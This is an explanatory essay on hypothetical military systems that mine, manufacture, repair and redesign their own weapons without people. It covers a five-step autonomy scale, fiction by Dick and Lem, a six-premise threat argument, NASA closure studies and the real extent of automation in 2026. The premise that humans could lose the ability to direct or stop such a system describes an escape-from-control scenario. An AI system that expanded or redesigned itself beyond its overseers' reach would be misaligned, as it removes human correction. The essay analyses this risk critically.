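# Military systems that mine, manufacture and deploy their own weapons

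## The scenario and the argument for taking it seriously

Self-sustaining weapons production is a hypothetical arrangement in which a military system mines raw materials, makes and deploys weapons, and replaces its own worn parts, all without people. In the more alarming versions, the system also builds more of its own factories and changes the designs of what it makes. No such system exists. The idea combines autonomous weapons, which diplomats in Geneva have discussed for about a decade, with machines that make machines, whose history Taylor and Dorin (2020) trace back to the late 1600s in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*. The two subjects have mostly developed separately. Taylor and Dorin, who both work on artificial life, ask whether manufacturing could someday run without human help, from mining to home delivery, and the same question can be asked about weapons.

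### The stages of a weapon's life

A small attack drone will do as an example, since it is simple as weapons go and still draws on most of modern industry.

| Stage | What happens | What people do there today |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Mines yield copper, lithium and rare earths; wells yield the oil for plastics | Geologists choose the site; crews drill, blast and haul |
| Refining | Smelters and chemical plants turn ore and oil into metals, battery salts, plastics and explosives | Operators watch the process, take samples and clear blockages |
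| Parts | Factories make motors, magnets, batteries, chips and fuzes | Technicians set up the machines, change tools and inspect the output |
| Assembly | The parts become a drone with a warhead | Workers solder, fasten and test, and fit the explosive |
| Deployment | The drone travels to the front and takes off | Drivers and soldiers carry, arm and launch it; commanders decide where it goes |
| Repair and replacement | Damaged drones go back into service, and so do worn factory machines | Soldiers swap rotors and batteries; mechanics replace bearings, cutters and pumps |
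| Redesign | The next batch differs from the last, say because the enemy has learned to jam it | Engineers study combat reports and test changes; officials approve and pay for them |

The repair row covers repairs to both weapons and the machines that make them. Repairing a drone returns one weapon to use, but the whole production chain depends on repairing machines such as the lathe that cut the drone's motor shaft, and a lathe is harder to make than a drone. The table also omits the work people do between these stages, including buying, scheduling, trucking, insuring and keeping the electricity on.

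Taylor and Dorin point out that other machines already make nearly every component of a modern gadget, and that people matter less and less at each step. This is a fair description of work on the product, but maintaining the machines is a separate matter. A plant can shed most of its production workers and still depend as much as ever on its mechanics and suppliers.

### Autonomy in attacking and autonomy in producing

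An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The nearest thing to an agreed international definition comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand, or if it can be used without killing anyone, for instance against equipment.

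The wording changed again before the treaty's 128 member states agreed on a final set of elements on 4 September 2026, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported. Before the adoption that evening, the group's chair put his reading of the definition on record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered and not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. He also said that a weapon stays inside the definition if soldiers send it against a whole class of objects and the machine chooses which ones to hit, and he contrasted this with an attack on a particular formation that the soldiers have picked out themselves. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the July draft of the definition workable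 and principled in a working paper, and had warned states against narrowing it.

Whether a weapon is autonomous does not depend on how it was made. If four people solder together a quadcopter from parts they bought, load it with image-recognition software and send it off to find a tank by itself, they have made an autonomous weapon system by hand. If robots in a plant with nobody inside forge, machine, fill and pack artillery shells, and a gun crew then chooses the target, aims and fires, the shells have no autonomy. A ban on autonomous weapons would cover the quadcopter but not the shell plant.

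Both examples are invented to show the contrast, but weapons like the quadcopter already exist. Countries are developing and using weapons that can select targets themselves, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The two kinds of autonomy can also mix in less obvious ways. A system could mine materials, build missiles and drive them to their launch sites without people, but still need an officer to approve every launch. It would count as self-sustaining weapons production because it deploys what it makes. Whether it also contained an autonomous weapon system would depend on what the missiles could do after launch.

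### Five steps

"Automated weapons production" can mean anything from a robot welding line to unattended industry on the scale of a whole country. The following unofficial working scale distinguishes these cases.

1. Automated plant. One site turns delivered materials into finished weapons with nobody on the production floor. People bring in the supplies, mend the machines and place the orders.
2. Automated supply chain. Mines, refineries, parts makers and assembly lines pass material along without human handling. People still maintain every link, and the machinery comes from outside.
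3. Self-sustaining production. The chain also deploys its weapons, and it makes and fits its own replacement parts, so it could carry on at a constant size if everybody left.
4. Self-expanding production. The chain makes additional machinery as well as spares. Capacity grows, and the growth compounds, because new machinery can make more machinery.
5. Production that redesigns its weapons. The system alters what it makes, in response to losses or countermeasures, and no engineer draws or approves the change.

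The gap between steps 2 and 3 is wider than it looks, because step 3 removes an easy way to stop the system. At step 2, a fully automatic chain still stops once its bearings wear out and nobody sends new ones, so its owners or their enemies can end it by cutting off the supply.

Step 4 is attractive for reasons unrelated to war. Taylor and Dorin use the term "maker-replicator" for a manufacturing machine that can also copy itself. The appeal they describe is mostly cost, because the owner pays for one machine, which becomes two, then four, then eight, for as long as the raw materials last. The uses they list include desalinating sea water, building solar collectors and mining asteroids. A state could therefore reach step 4 through a civilian programme and only later consider using it to make weapons.

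Step 5 fits the scale least well. Design software could alter a weapon that an ordinary, fully staffed factory then builds, so a military could reach this step without reaching steps 3 or 4. It comes last because it removes the people who decide what the system makes, whereas the earlier steps remove only the people who do the making. People who work on maker-replicators generally don't want this step. Taylor and Dorin report that they usually see evolution in their machines as a danger to guard against, since the designers might lose control as the machines developed unexpected abilities.

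### Where the picture came from

The fullest early pictures of weapons production without people are in science fiction. Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953) is set six years into a war between the Soviet Union and a UN side that has lost most of North America and moved its governments to the Moon. Old factories deep underground make "claws", small bladed robots that find people by their warmth. At first human technicians on the Moon work on the designs. Then the claws start repairing themselves, people keep away from the factories, and types that nobody ordered appear, such as a wounded soldier on a crutch and a small boy with a teddy bear, both made to get soldiers to open the bunker door. UN troops wear radiation tabs that disable the claws, but the tabs don't affect the new types, which are lined with lead. In the final scene an officer realises that one type carries a bomb meant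 for the other types. Two characters separately say the claws were built because the Russians would have built them otherwise.

Dick added mining two years later, in *Autofac* (1955). A worldwide network of automatic factories, which a government institute set up during a war, goes on supplying the survivors after the war ends. Search machines find ore, carts haul it, and driverless trucks deliver milk and razor blades. Each factory keeps to its own territory, but nothing limits the network as a whole, and it has already used up half a dozen basic minerals. The survivors can't turn it off, because its instructions allow it to shut down only when its output merely duplicates outside production, and there is none, since the network has all the equipment. So they pile up tungsten, which two of the factories lack, at a spot both can reach. The factories fight over the pile, cut off deliveries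 to people and spend the next year making weapons to use against each other.

The Kansas City factory ends up in ruins, but a level far below is still running. History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* describes how the factory shoots out a torrent of metal seeds at the end, and suggests that Dick may have drawn on the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata.

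In *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century* (1983), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem reviews a fictional military history dated 2105. In it, armies replace their soldiers with machines for economic reasons. A warplane cost as much as a good car in the First World War and thirty cars in the Second, and at that rate each superpower would eventually be able to afford only twenty to twenty-five new warplanes over eighty years. Machine intelligence meanwhile keeps getting cheaper, so in the end armies become swarms of synthetic insects, which are also small and scattered enough to survive a nuclear strike.

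Weapons production then moves from the defence industry to the battlefield. Some swarms leave the factory as unfinished blocks and fuse into a weapon only where they will fight. People design and build the early swarms, but later "nonliving microdesigners" design the weapons, test them in combat and send them for mass production. In Lem's account, arms talks fail because a new invention always makes the agreement obsolete before the negotiators finish it.

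These stories aren't evidence, because an author can skip whatever would have broken the sequence of events. Lem's cheap circuits grow in a solution of silicates, silver and "a secret ingredient". Dick's underground works produce a robot child good enough to fool soldiers, but he doesn't explain the machine tools. He did notice one real difficulty in "Autofac", where the settlers beat the network by finding an element it couldn't get enough of. The stories are useful because they contain claims about factories, weapons and governments, most of which are specific enough for engineers and historians to check.

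### The argument in six premises

Neither Dick nor Lem set out an argument that governments should worry about such systems, and Taylor and Dorin write about self-reproducing machines in general. The argument below is a reconstruction, made up of the claims someone would need to defend to treat the scenario as a real threat.

1. Production can become self-sufficient. A set of machines could obtain its own materials and energy, make every part it needs and keep itself in repair, without people and without deliveries.
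2. It can grow fast enough to matter. The system could enlarge its own capacity before other states, or its owners, had time to respond.
3. It can change its own designs. The weapons would improve, or at least alter, with no human engineer deciding how.
4. People could lose control of it. They could reach a state in which they could no longer direct, correct or stop the system at acceptable cost.
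5. Rivalry would push states to build it. Even a government that saw the danger would go ahead, for fear that an opponent would do so first.
6. Present agreements would not prevent it. No treaty now in force forbids such a system, or would let other states detect one in time.

If all six hold, states could legally and hastily build a source of weapons that keeps growing after they can no longer stop it.

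These claims need different kinds of evidence. Engineers can say a good deal about the first three. The fourth depends partly on engineering and partly on how armies and governments behave when something goes wrong. The fifth is a question of strategy, and past arms races provide evidence about it. Readers can check much of the sixth against the treaties.

The argument also depends on some premises more than others. Without premise 3 the danger would be smaller, but an arsenal that doubled every year with fixed designs would still frighten neighbouring countries, and Dick's network is stripping the planet of minerals while it is still delivering milk. Premise 4 isn't needed either if the worry is about conquest, since a government in perfect control of a self-expanding arsenal might be the worse prospect for everyone else. Premise 1 is harder to do without. A system that has to import even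 a few of its parts can grow only as fast as the imports arrive, so if self-sufficiency fails, premise 2 becomes doubtful too.

The version with all six premises needs every one of them to be true, and it is easy to overestimate how likely that is. If each premise had a four-in-five chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all six would be about 26 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the individual chances. The premises are also not independent. A state racing a rival has less time for testing and more reason to take people out of the loop, so whatever makes premise 5 more likely probably makes premise 4 more likely too.

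## Whether a production system can make everything it needs

Premise 1 requires what engineers call closure. A production system's closure is the degree to which it can make everything it needs to run and to build another like itself. Much of the detailed work on closure concerns factories on the Moon, where every imported spare part has to travel by rocket. The classic study came from a team that NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education gathered at the University of Santa Clara in California for about ten weeks in the summer of 1980. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the team's design for a lunar factory that would build copies of itself.

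### Matter, energy, information and control

A system has closure in matter if it can turn raw materials into every part it contains. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, an engineering paper, includes the parts of the tools that make the other parts, and puts the necessary level of closure near 100 per cent. A machine shop would fall short if it could cut every shaft and gear for its lathes but had to buy its grinding wheels. Once the wheels ran out, it couldn't sharpen its cutting tools and would start to produce scrap.

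Energy closure requires enough power in the right form, and the supply must grow with the system. A factory that copies all its machines but not its power station has twice the machinery on the same supply. For one of its designs, the NASA team chose solar cells over a nuclear reactor, partly because a reactor would have been hard for the factory to copy.

Information means designs, software and process settings. If a plant can make every component of a motor controller but the original supplier never released the program that runs on it, the replacement controller won't start, even if its hardware has no defects.

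Control means deciding what to do next and dealing with whatever goes wrong. Suppose an acid pipe cracks. The system has the drawings and a spare pipe, but its software misinterprets the falling pressure as a sensor fault and keeps the pumps running until the tank is empty.

The NASA team counted control as part of information, but separating the two is useful because people can supply control remotely. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey of the field, describes a version of the lunar factory in which workers on Earth would direct the machines while the factory copied its own hardware. A weapons plant of this kind could make all its own parts and still need human operators to keep running.

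A system also has to make enough of each item, and make it fast enough. Filling a gap usually means adding a machine, whose own parts may create new gaps. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, this process ends only if each part in the design requires, on average, less than one new part that the design doesn't yet contain. Otherwise, the list of parts grows forever. A design with 1,000 kinds of part, each requiring half a new part on average, grows by 500, then 250, then 125, and so on, until it reaches 2,000. With an average of 0.9 it reaches 10,000, and with 0.99 it reaches 100,000.

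Two NASA engineers, Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, argued that a finite set of machines can make every kind of part in the world's machines, because the number of kinds is finite. That seems right, but a finite set can still be enormous. The 1980 team conceded that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

### NASA's lunar factory

The team's more detailed design starts from a seed factory, a first set of machines that builds the rest. It lands on the Moon and unpacks itself over a year into a disc 120 metres across. Robots dig lunar soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements. Other machines cast and cut parts, and assembly robots use them to expand the factory.

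| Subsystem | Job | Estimated mass in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation network | Lets the mobile robots fix their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into foundation slabs with focused sunlight | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extracts elements; makes acids and other chemicals | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Fabrication | Casts and machines parts | 0.1 to 20.4 |
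| Assembly, warehouse and transport | Store parts, move them and fit them together | 2.1 to 3.2 |
| Mobile repair robots | Install new machinery and mend the old | 4 |
| Central computer | Schedules and supervises the work | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |
| Total | | 63.1 to 145.6 |

The design's best-known figures, a seed of 100 tonnes and a replication time of one year, were trial values chosen by the team. A hundred tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon, it lay between the figures in earlier studies, and NASA's former administrator had already used it in public. The engineers then estimated the mass of each subsystem, and their range for the total included 100 tonnes. This makes the assumption look reasonable, but they described the subsystem figures as crude estimates.

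Their work on raw materials goes deeper. For each element they calculated an extraction ratio, which is the mass of soil the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of product:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 0.93. Lunar soil is about 6.8 per cent aluminium, so a product that is one-tenth aluminium needs only 1.6 kg of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only about 14 parts per million of the soil, so a product that is just 1 per cent copper would need nearly 750 kg per kilogram.

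The team designed the factory to avoid rare elements. A factory that used the 84 elements of American industry would need 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of product, and according to an appendix, using so many elements could stretch the replication time to between 100 and 1,000 years. With 18 elements, the soil needed falls to 45 kg. In every case the team examined, the first 90 per cent of closure takes only 2 to 14 kg of soil, and the last few per cent account for nearly all the soil needed.

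With those 18 elements the team calculated 100 per cent closure, which means that the soil holds enough of the right elements but doesn't show that the factory could turn them into bearings and computers. Even the supply of elements is tight. The team's budget allots all 200 kg of the hydrogen available each year and allows 5 per cent for losses, so one bad leak could leave the factory short. The team couldn't attempt a full element-by-element count of every machine in the factory.

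For finished parts, the team relied on earlier studies of space factories that weren't designed to copy themselves. Those studies estimated closure at 90 to 96 per cent. The remaining parts, which engineers call "vitamin parts", might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Chip-making is the least developed part of the lunar design. The low estimate for the fabrication sector is 137 kg, which can't include a chip plant. The table of masses lists 3,000 kg for electronics separately, in brackets, and leaves it out of the totals. An appendix puts the chip-making equipment at 7,000 kg, citing a personal communication.

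Controlling such a factory was also an unsolved problem. Freitas (1981) wrote that existing automation technology made its design feasible, but designing the factory is a smaller task than running it. The NASA report places the necessary machine intelligence beyond the state of the art in 1980, though within reach in two or three decades. The seed's computers needed about 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits in a phone. Robots that could find and mend a burst pipe are much harder to supply. *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, a later study of how to start a lunar industry, finds that most of the necessary advances are in robotics and 3D printing.

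### The closure ratio and what it hides

The usual measure of all this is the closure ratio, the share of a system's own parts, usually by mass, that it can make from local materials. If c is that share, each kilogram of output contains 1 − c kilograms of imports, so

output = imports / (1 − c)

At 90 per cent closure, one imported kilogram supports 10 kg of output. At 96 per cent it supports 25 kg, and at 99 per cent 100 kg. A system can therefore produce much more than it imports without being self-sufficient, but its imports still have to grow with the system. A 100-tonne factory at 96 per cent closure needs 4 tonnes of imports to make its first copy, and 4,000 tonnes to make a thousand copies.

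Counting by mass can be misleading because the lightest parts often have the longest supply chains. For example, a 2.5 kg attack drone might contain 25 grams of chips and sensors that its makers have to import (the figures are invented but plausible). The drone is 99 per cent closed by mass, but it can't fly without those parts. The plant that makes them may also be larger and more complicated than all the other plants in the chain combined.

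One tonne of those chips and sensors is enough for 40,000 drones, so a government that couldn't make them could stockpile them before a war and keep building drones for a long time under a blockade. Production would stop when the stockpile ran out, but an opponent who cut off imports might wait years to see the effect.

### One drone, from ore to weapon

The parts of a small attack drone differ greatly in how hard they are to close.

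| Part | Route from raw material | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Frame and propellers | Oil or gas to plastic, then moulding | Few; wood would do for some of it |
| Motor windings | Copper ore to metal, then wire, then an insulating coat | A long route, but old technology |
| Motor magnets | Rare-earth ore to neodymium, then an alloy with iron and boron, then pressing and baking | Separating rare earths that are nearly identical chemically |
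| Battery | Lithium, graphite and metal ores to purified powders, then coated foils and sealed cells | Purity, special electrolytes and very dry workrooms |
| Chips and sensors | Quartz to ultra-pure silicon, then wafers, then hundreds of processing steps | The machines, chemicals and cleanliness that those steps demand |
| Warhead | Gas and air to ammonia, then nitric acid, then explosive; a separate route for the detonator | Handling materials that can destroy the plant |

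Chips are the hardest of these to make, mainly because of the production machinery. Raw materials are a much smaller problem. The NASA team estimated that 4 kg of boron, which chip-makers add to silicon in traces, would be enough for between one and ten tonnes of chips. The machines that print the finest circuits come from one company, ASML in the Netherlands, which depends on a large network of suppliers for optics, lasers and precision parts. A drone can fly on much older chips, which older machines can make, but an old chip plant still needs pure gases, light-sensitive chemicals, filters and a steady flow of spares. A self-sufficient production system would have to make all of those too.

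Magnets and batteries are hard to make mainly because of the chemistry. Rare-earth refiners separate neodymium from similar elements by passing solutions through long chains of tanks, because each pass separates them only slightly. Battery makers need several very pure minerals and an electrolyte whose usual salt contains fluorine. A system could in principle do all this on one site, but it would then also have to make the tanks, solvents, furnaces and seals.

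The chemistry of explosives is more than a century old, and the difficulty is mostly in controlling the process. A mishap that would spoil a batch in an ordinary plant can, in an explosives plant, destroy the machines that would have done the repairs. A single missing material can also force a worse process. In the lunar design, the NASA team could not rely on the common industrial route to nitric acid because it uses a platinum catalyst, and platinum is rare on the Moon. They instead chose to pass nitrogen and oxygen through an electric spark, which yields about 2.5 per cent nitric oxide at best.

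Designers can choose weapons that are easier for the system to make entirely by itself, much as the NASA team cut the number of elements from 84 to 18. Ordinary iron-based ceramic magnets could replace the rare-earth ones, though the motors would be heavier and the range shorter. A weapon can even work without chips. Germany's V-1 flying bomb of 1944 held its course with gyroscopes and measured distance with a small propeller that drove a counter. A military that wanted quantity more than quality might accept such weapons, but a factory without people would still need chips for its own robots, machine tools and computers.

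### What experimenters have built

The NASA team proposed four phases. In phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy builds another to prove that it can. In phase B, the system also makes useful products. In phase C, it receives only bars, sheets and ingots, and has to make its own parts and the machines that make them. In phase D, it starts from ore and soil. The team expected C to be much harder than A or B, and D to be the hardest.

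How much a copying experiment proves depends on what the experimenters give the machine. Freitas and Gilbreath describe an extreme case in which a working robot plugs a fuse into the next robot in a row, which is complete except for that fuse. This produces a second working robot, but nearly all the work of making it took place before the experiment began.

Laboratory robots have done better than that, but they have stayed close to phase A. *More Recent Developments*, a guide to work since the 1960s, recommends a 2020 review by Matthew Moses and Gregory Chirikjian that covers the physical machines up to 2019. Chirikjian's group built a robot in 2003 that assembled a copy of itself from prefabricated subsystems, and another in 2010 that worked from much simpler components. In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University stacked four cubes into a small tower that could bend, pick up more cubes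 and build a second tower in about two and a half minutes. People had made the cubes, each with its own motor and electronics, and put them within the tower's reach. In the same year, another team set electronic tiles drifting on a cushion of air, and a string of five tiles linked loose ones into a copy of itself.

In 2025 a Columbia University team that included Lipson described modular robots built from magnetic bars. The robots grow by attaching more bars, which can make them faster, but they don't make the bars themselves.

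The engineer Adrian Bowyer began the RepRap project at the University of Bath in 2005. Its 3D printers make some of their own parts from plastic filament, which is a small part of what phase C requires. Early models could print about half of their parts by number, excluding nuts and bolts. The owner buys the motors, electronics, metal rods and heated nozzle, and assembles the printer by hand. The parts it can't print include nearly everything that would be difficult for a self-sufficient factory to make.

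A lathe can make only a small share of its own parts, but a shop with about a dozen different machine tools can make nearly all the parts for its own machines if people plan the cuts and do the assembly. In an appendix to the NASA report, W. E. Bradley describes a firm in Muncy, Pennsylvania, that made food-processing and paper-pulp machinery. It had a foundry, a machine shop, a woodworking shop and its own toolmakers, and he thought it could almost have duplicated itself with human help. He then considered replacing the workers with mobile robots and listed what the shop would still have to bring in, including computer chips, power, motors or belts, abrasives and steel stock.

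None of these machines or workshops has made a working copy of itself from raw material without people. The experiments show that robots can assemble parts that suit them, and the machine shops show that a small set of tools can make metal parts. Nobody has combined the two, or added the mines, refineries and chip plants needed to supply them.

### Closing a whole economy instead of a site

A defender of premise 1 can reply that the test should apply to the whole world economy rather than a single site, because the world economy already makes every machine it uses. Freitas and Gilbreath think an industrial economy with people in it clearly achieves closure. Chip plants already exist, so nobody needs to shrink one to fit inside a seed factory. If companies automated the remaining jobs one after another, the economy would stay closed in matter and energy throughout and would eventually run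 without human workers.

I'd call this the best argument for premise 1 if it didn't rest so heavily on the phrase "the remaining jobs".

The economy can make everything it needs today because people repair it. The same arithmetic applies to labour as to mass. If people do 1 per cent of the work, each hour they work supports 100 hours of production. But if that 1 per cent includes all the unusual repairs, production still fails without them.

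No single country is closed in this way either. States that design advanced chips import the machines that make them, and most of the world's rare-earth refining takes place in China. A national system would have to duplicate industries that now exist in only a few places. It would need their products most during a war, when it would be least able to buy them. A worldwide system would avoid that problem, but it wouldn't belong to one military. Thousands of firms and many governments would own parts of it and could withhold what they make unless they had already lost control of their plants, so in this version premise 1 depends on premise 4.

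A producer may have little reason to make the last few per cent of what it needs. The NASA team thought it might well be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent closure and ship the rest from Earth, even at the price of a rocket launch. An ordinary arms maker on Earth has still less reason to make its own chips, since it can have them delivered by lorry. Only governments that expect a blockade have a real motive to make everything, and stockpiling supplies is much easier for them than building a closed economy.

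## How much of weapons production runs without people in 2026

In 2026, automation is uneven across the stages of weapons production, from mining to final assembly. Driverless trucks carry iron ore day and night in Western Australia, while workers at a new Ohio factory for autonomous combat aircraft assemble the planes by hand.

### Mines and refineries

Haulage has changed more than any other part of mining. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China. The total includes trucks that are only "autonomous-ready", so some may still have drivers. A year earlier, the trade publication Mining Technology reported the firm's figures as 3,832 worldwide and 2,090 in China. If the firm counted the same way both times, China accounts for about 95 per cent of the growth.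 The 2025 article included a forecast of nearly 5,000 trucks worldwide by the end of 2030, and the count passed that number within a year.

Driverless mining trucks have spread slowly. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu introduced the first commercial system in 2008 and has only now put its 1,000th very large driverless truck to work, at a gold mine in Nevada, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck*.

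The Baishihu coal mine in China had the largest driverless fleet at a single site in 2025, with 420 trucks. Huawei's *North China's Yimin Mine deploys world's first fleet* (2025) describes how the operator of the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia started 100 driverless electric trucks in May 2025. The operator plans to have more than 300. In Australia, Evans's *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* reports that Rio Tinto has automated more than 90 per cent of its trucks in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region in the north-west. The Roy Hill mine finished converting all 78 of its ordinary Caterpillar and Hitachi trucks in late 2025, so a mine doesn't have to buy a new fleet to go driverless. The mine's owner and its supplier say the converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion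 tonnes* (2026).

Driving was one of the easier mining jobs to automate because, Evans explains, trucks follow repeatable routes in a controlled environment, whereas drilling, blasting and maintenance are less predictable. Keeping the environment controlled takes work. When a reporter visited Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi mine for BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, her car needed precise GPS equipment to enter the trucks' zone, and a controller first had to confirm that the system could detect it. Even so, she saw a couple of trucks stopped by a rough road. Other trucks have lost their grip on wet roads. An autonomous train once ran into the back of a broken-down train while workers were repairing the front of it, though they got clear in time. A mine supplying a war would also have to cope with cratered roads and jammed GPS.

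Greater Nammuldi had just over 50 driverless trucks and about 400 people on site at the time of that visit. Staff drove the excavators, loaders and bulldozers, while controllers in Perth, 1,500 km away, watched about 25 trucks each. Rio Tinto has advertised for a supervisor to lead up to 20 such controllers and work with the maintenance, planning and engineering teams. Komatsu and Caterpillar were developing driverless excavators and loaders, so the number of people on site may fall.

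Most of the world's mines are far less automated than those in the Pilbara. Mining Technology reported an estimate that 4.2 per cent of trucks, surface drills and underground loaders were autonomous, ready for autonomy or remotely operated. Li Binghao, a mining researcher whom Evans interviewed, expects underground mines to stay semi-autonomous for the foreseeable future. The biggest driverless fleets work in coal and iron ore mines, whereas the copper, lithium and rare earths for drones often come from smaller mines.

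Refiners automated much of their work decades ago. In a modern smelter or chemical plant, software adjusts the temperatures, flows and pressures while a few operators watch from a control room. A plant can run this way for months, but hot and corrosive materials wear out the equipment. Every so often the owner has to shut the plant down and send in large crews, who can spend several weeks opening the vessels, scraping them clean, inspecting the welds and replacing worn parts.

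### Factories that run in the dark

A "lights-out" or "dark" factory needs no lighting because nobody works in it. Under the trade magazine Assembly's strict definition, no human hand touches the product during manufacture. Few factories that use the label meet that standard, but unattended machining is common. A worker fills a rack with metal blanks in the afternoon, a machine cuts them overnight, and in the morning someone clears away the chips and replaces the blunt tools.

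The Japanese company FANUC, whose robots build robots, comes closer than most to production without people. Machine Design's *Barely There* cites an estimate that its factory makes 50 robots a day and can run unattended for up to 30 days. FANUC's own account is more modest. The company says it has automated every process in making its servo amplifiers, which control motors, from mounting the circuit boards to the final test. But in the factory that makes its Robodrill machine tools, which cut parts for other machines, robots assemble the spindles "alongside human workers". This is exacting work, because a slight misalignment of the spindle, the fast-turning shaft that holds the cutting tool, spoils every part the machine cuts.

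Claims about newer dark factories need careful reading. When the Chinese company Xiaomi opened a phone plant near Beijing in 2024, its founder said that "100% of the key processes are automated", according to New Atlas. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* puts automation of the whole production line at 81 per cent and says that people still supervise and maintain it. Both figures come from Xiaomi and could be true, depending on which processes the company considers key. At ten million phones a year, the plant would make about one every three seconds, which matches the rate New Atlas gave but is a third of the "one phone per second" in Xiaomi's marketing.

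Neither percentage shows how long the plant would keep running without people. That length of time would matter more for self-sustaining production, but companies seldom publish it. FANUC's 30 days is a rare example, and it is an estimate.

Car plants still need people to install the wiring and fit the interior, but carmakers have automated every other step, according to Vezess' *Elveszik az autógyártók munkáját* (2026), a Hungarian report on research by the analysts Gartner and Warburg Research. Wiring is difficult for robots because a cable harness is floppy and lies differently each time. The analysts expect the first car plant with only robots on the assembly line by 2030, and think carmakers will have to redesign their cars to make it possible. Vezess predicts that some of the displaced workers will maintain the robots.

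That prediction fits today's dark factories. People still design the robotic systems, oversee the software, maintain the equipment and resolve faults, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *The Tech Enabling China's 'Dark Factories'*. Siemens, which sells factory software, suggests that many manufacturers should aim for a "lights-sparse" factory, where only certain areas or phases run unattended. On the working scale set out earlier, a few plants reach step 1, the automated plant, for days or weeks at a time.

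### Weapons factories

Anduril, a young American company known for autonomous weapons, relies on technicians to build them at Arsenal-1, its factory near Columbus, Ohio. The factory's first product is the Fury, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside piloted fighters. About 30 workers began production in March 2026. *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) describes the factory as "decidedly hands-on". Each aircraft moves through 22 workstations, where technicians build the structure, install the hydraulics, fuel lines and electronics, fit the landing gear, wings and engine, and test the result.

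Anduril finished its first Ohio-built Fury drone in July 2026, when the plant had about 140 workers (Donaldson, 2026, *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone*). On a single shift, each aircraft moves to the next station every five days, which gives about 50 aircraft a year, Anduril's initial target. Three shifts could build up to 12 a month. The company plans to reach that rate by hiring, and it has promised the state of Ohio 4,008 jobs.

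John Malone, who runs Fury production, avoids robots because of what he saw while working at Tesla, according to Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026). He said Tesla's attempt to automate everything on the Model 3 line threatened the whole increase in production, and the company ended up building cars in a tent in the car park. He prefers to start by hand and see which jobs suit machines, and his candidates are painting, building subassemblies and moving aircraft between stations. He also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a massive robot for installing wings would be very hard to change later.

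Anduril has instead made the aircraft easier to build. It uses aluminium where others might use titanium, avoids castings and forgings, and says that 94 per cent of the components are commercially available, including a business-jet engine. Simple designs should eventually make automation easier. But buying so many parts from outside puts Arsenal-1 at the end of a very long supply chain, and when parts are late, unfinished aircraft wait on the line.

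Ukraine and Russia make drones in far larger numbers, also largely by hand. Ukrainian firms made more than two million first-person-view drones in 2024, which are small attack drones that a pilot steers by video, and Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of various types the year before. In Ukrainian workshops, people screw motors to frames, solder wires to circuit boards and load the software, and volunteers do the same at home. Many of the motors, batteries and chips come from China. Russia concentrates more of its work in large plants, such as the one at Alabuga in Tatarstan that builds long-range Geran attack drones, but those plants also rely on assembly workers. A film on the Russian defence ministry's television channel in July 2025 showed teenagers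 among them.

Hand assembly suits the war in Ukraine because jamming and other countermeasures can make a drone design obsolete within weeks. A worker can learn a new wiring layout in an afternoon, while an engineer might need longer to reprogram a robot line and make new fixtures for it. Small workshops are also harder to find and bomb than one big automated plant. Ukraine and Russia have shown that a country can make millions of drones a year without automating assembly, so wanting large numbers is a weaker reason to remove people than a shortage of workers would be.

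The Pentagon announced the Replicator programme in August 2023 to field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems quickly, mainly to deter China. The name is misleading, since it refers to quantity and nothing in the programme copies itself. The first contracts, in May 2024, went to suppliers of aerial drones, uncrewed boats and anti-drone defences. A second phase, announced in September 2024, focused on anti-drone defences.

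### Making weapons near the front

Some militaries want to move part of production closer to the fighting because supply convoys might not get through. The American company Firestorm Labs puts industrial 3D printers into shipping containers to make drone airframes on site. The printers still need powder, and a crew has to add motors, batteries and electronics from elsewhere. *RE-ARM*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes inexpensive equipment for making solid rocket motors and new ways to produce and mix the propellant, which the laboratory calls a rocket factory in a box. Its stated purpose is to let more companies make rocket motors affordably, not to reduce the number of people involved.

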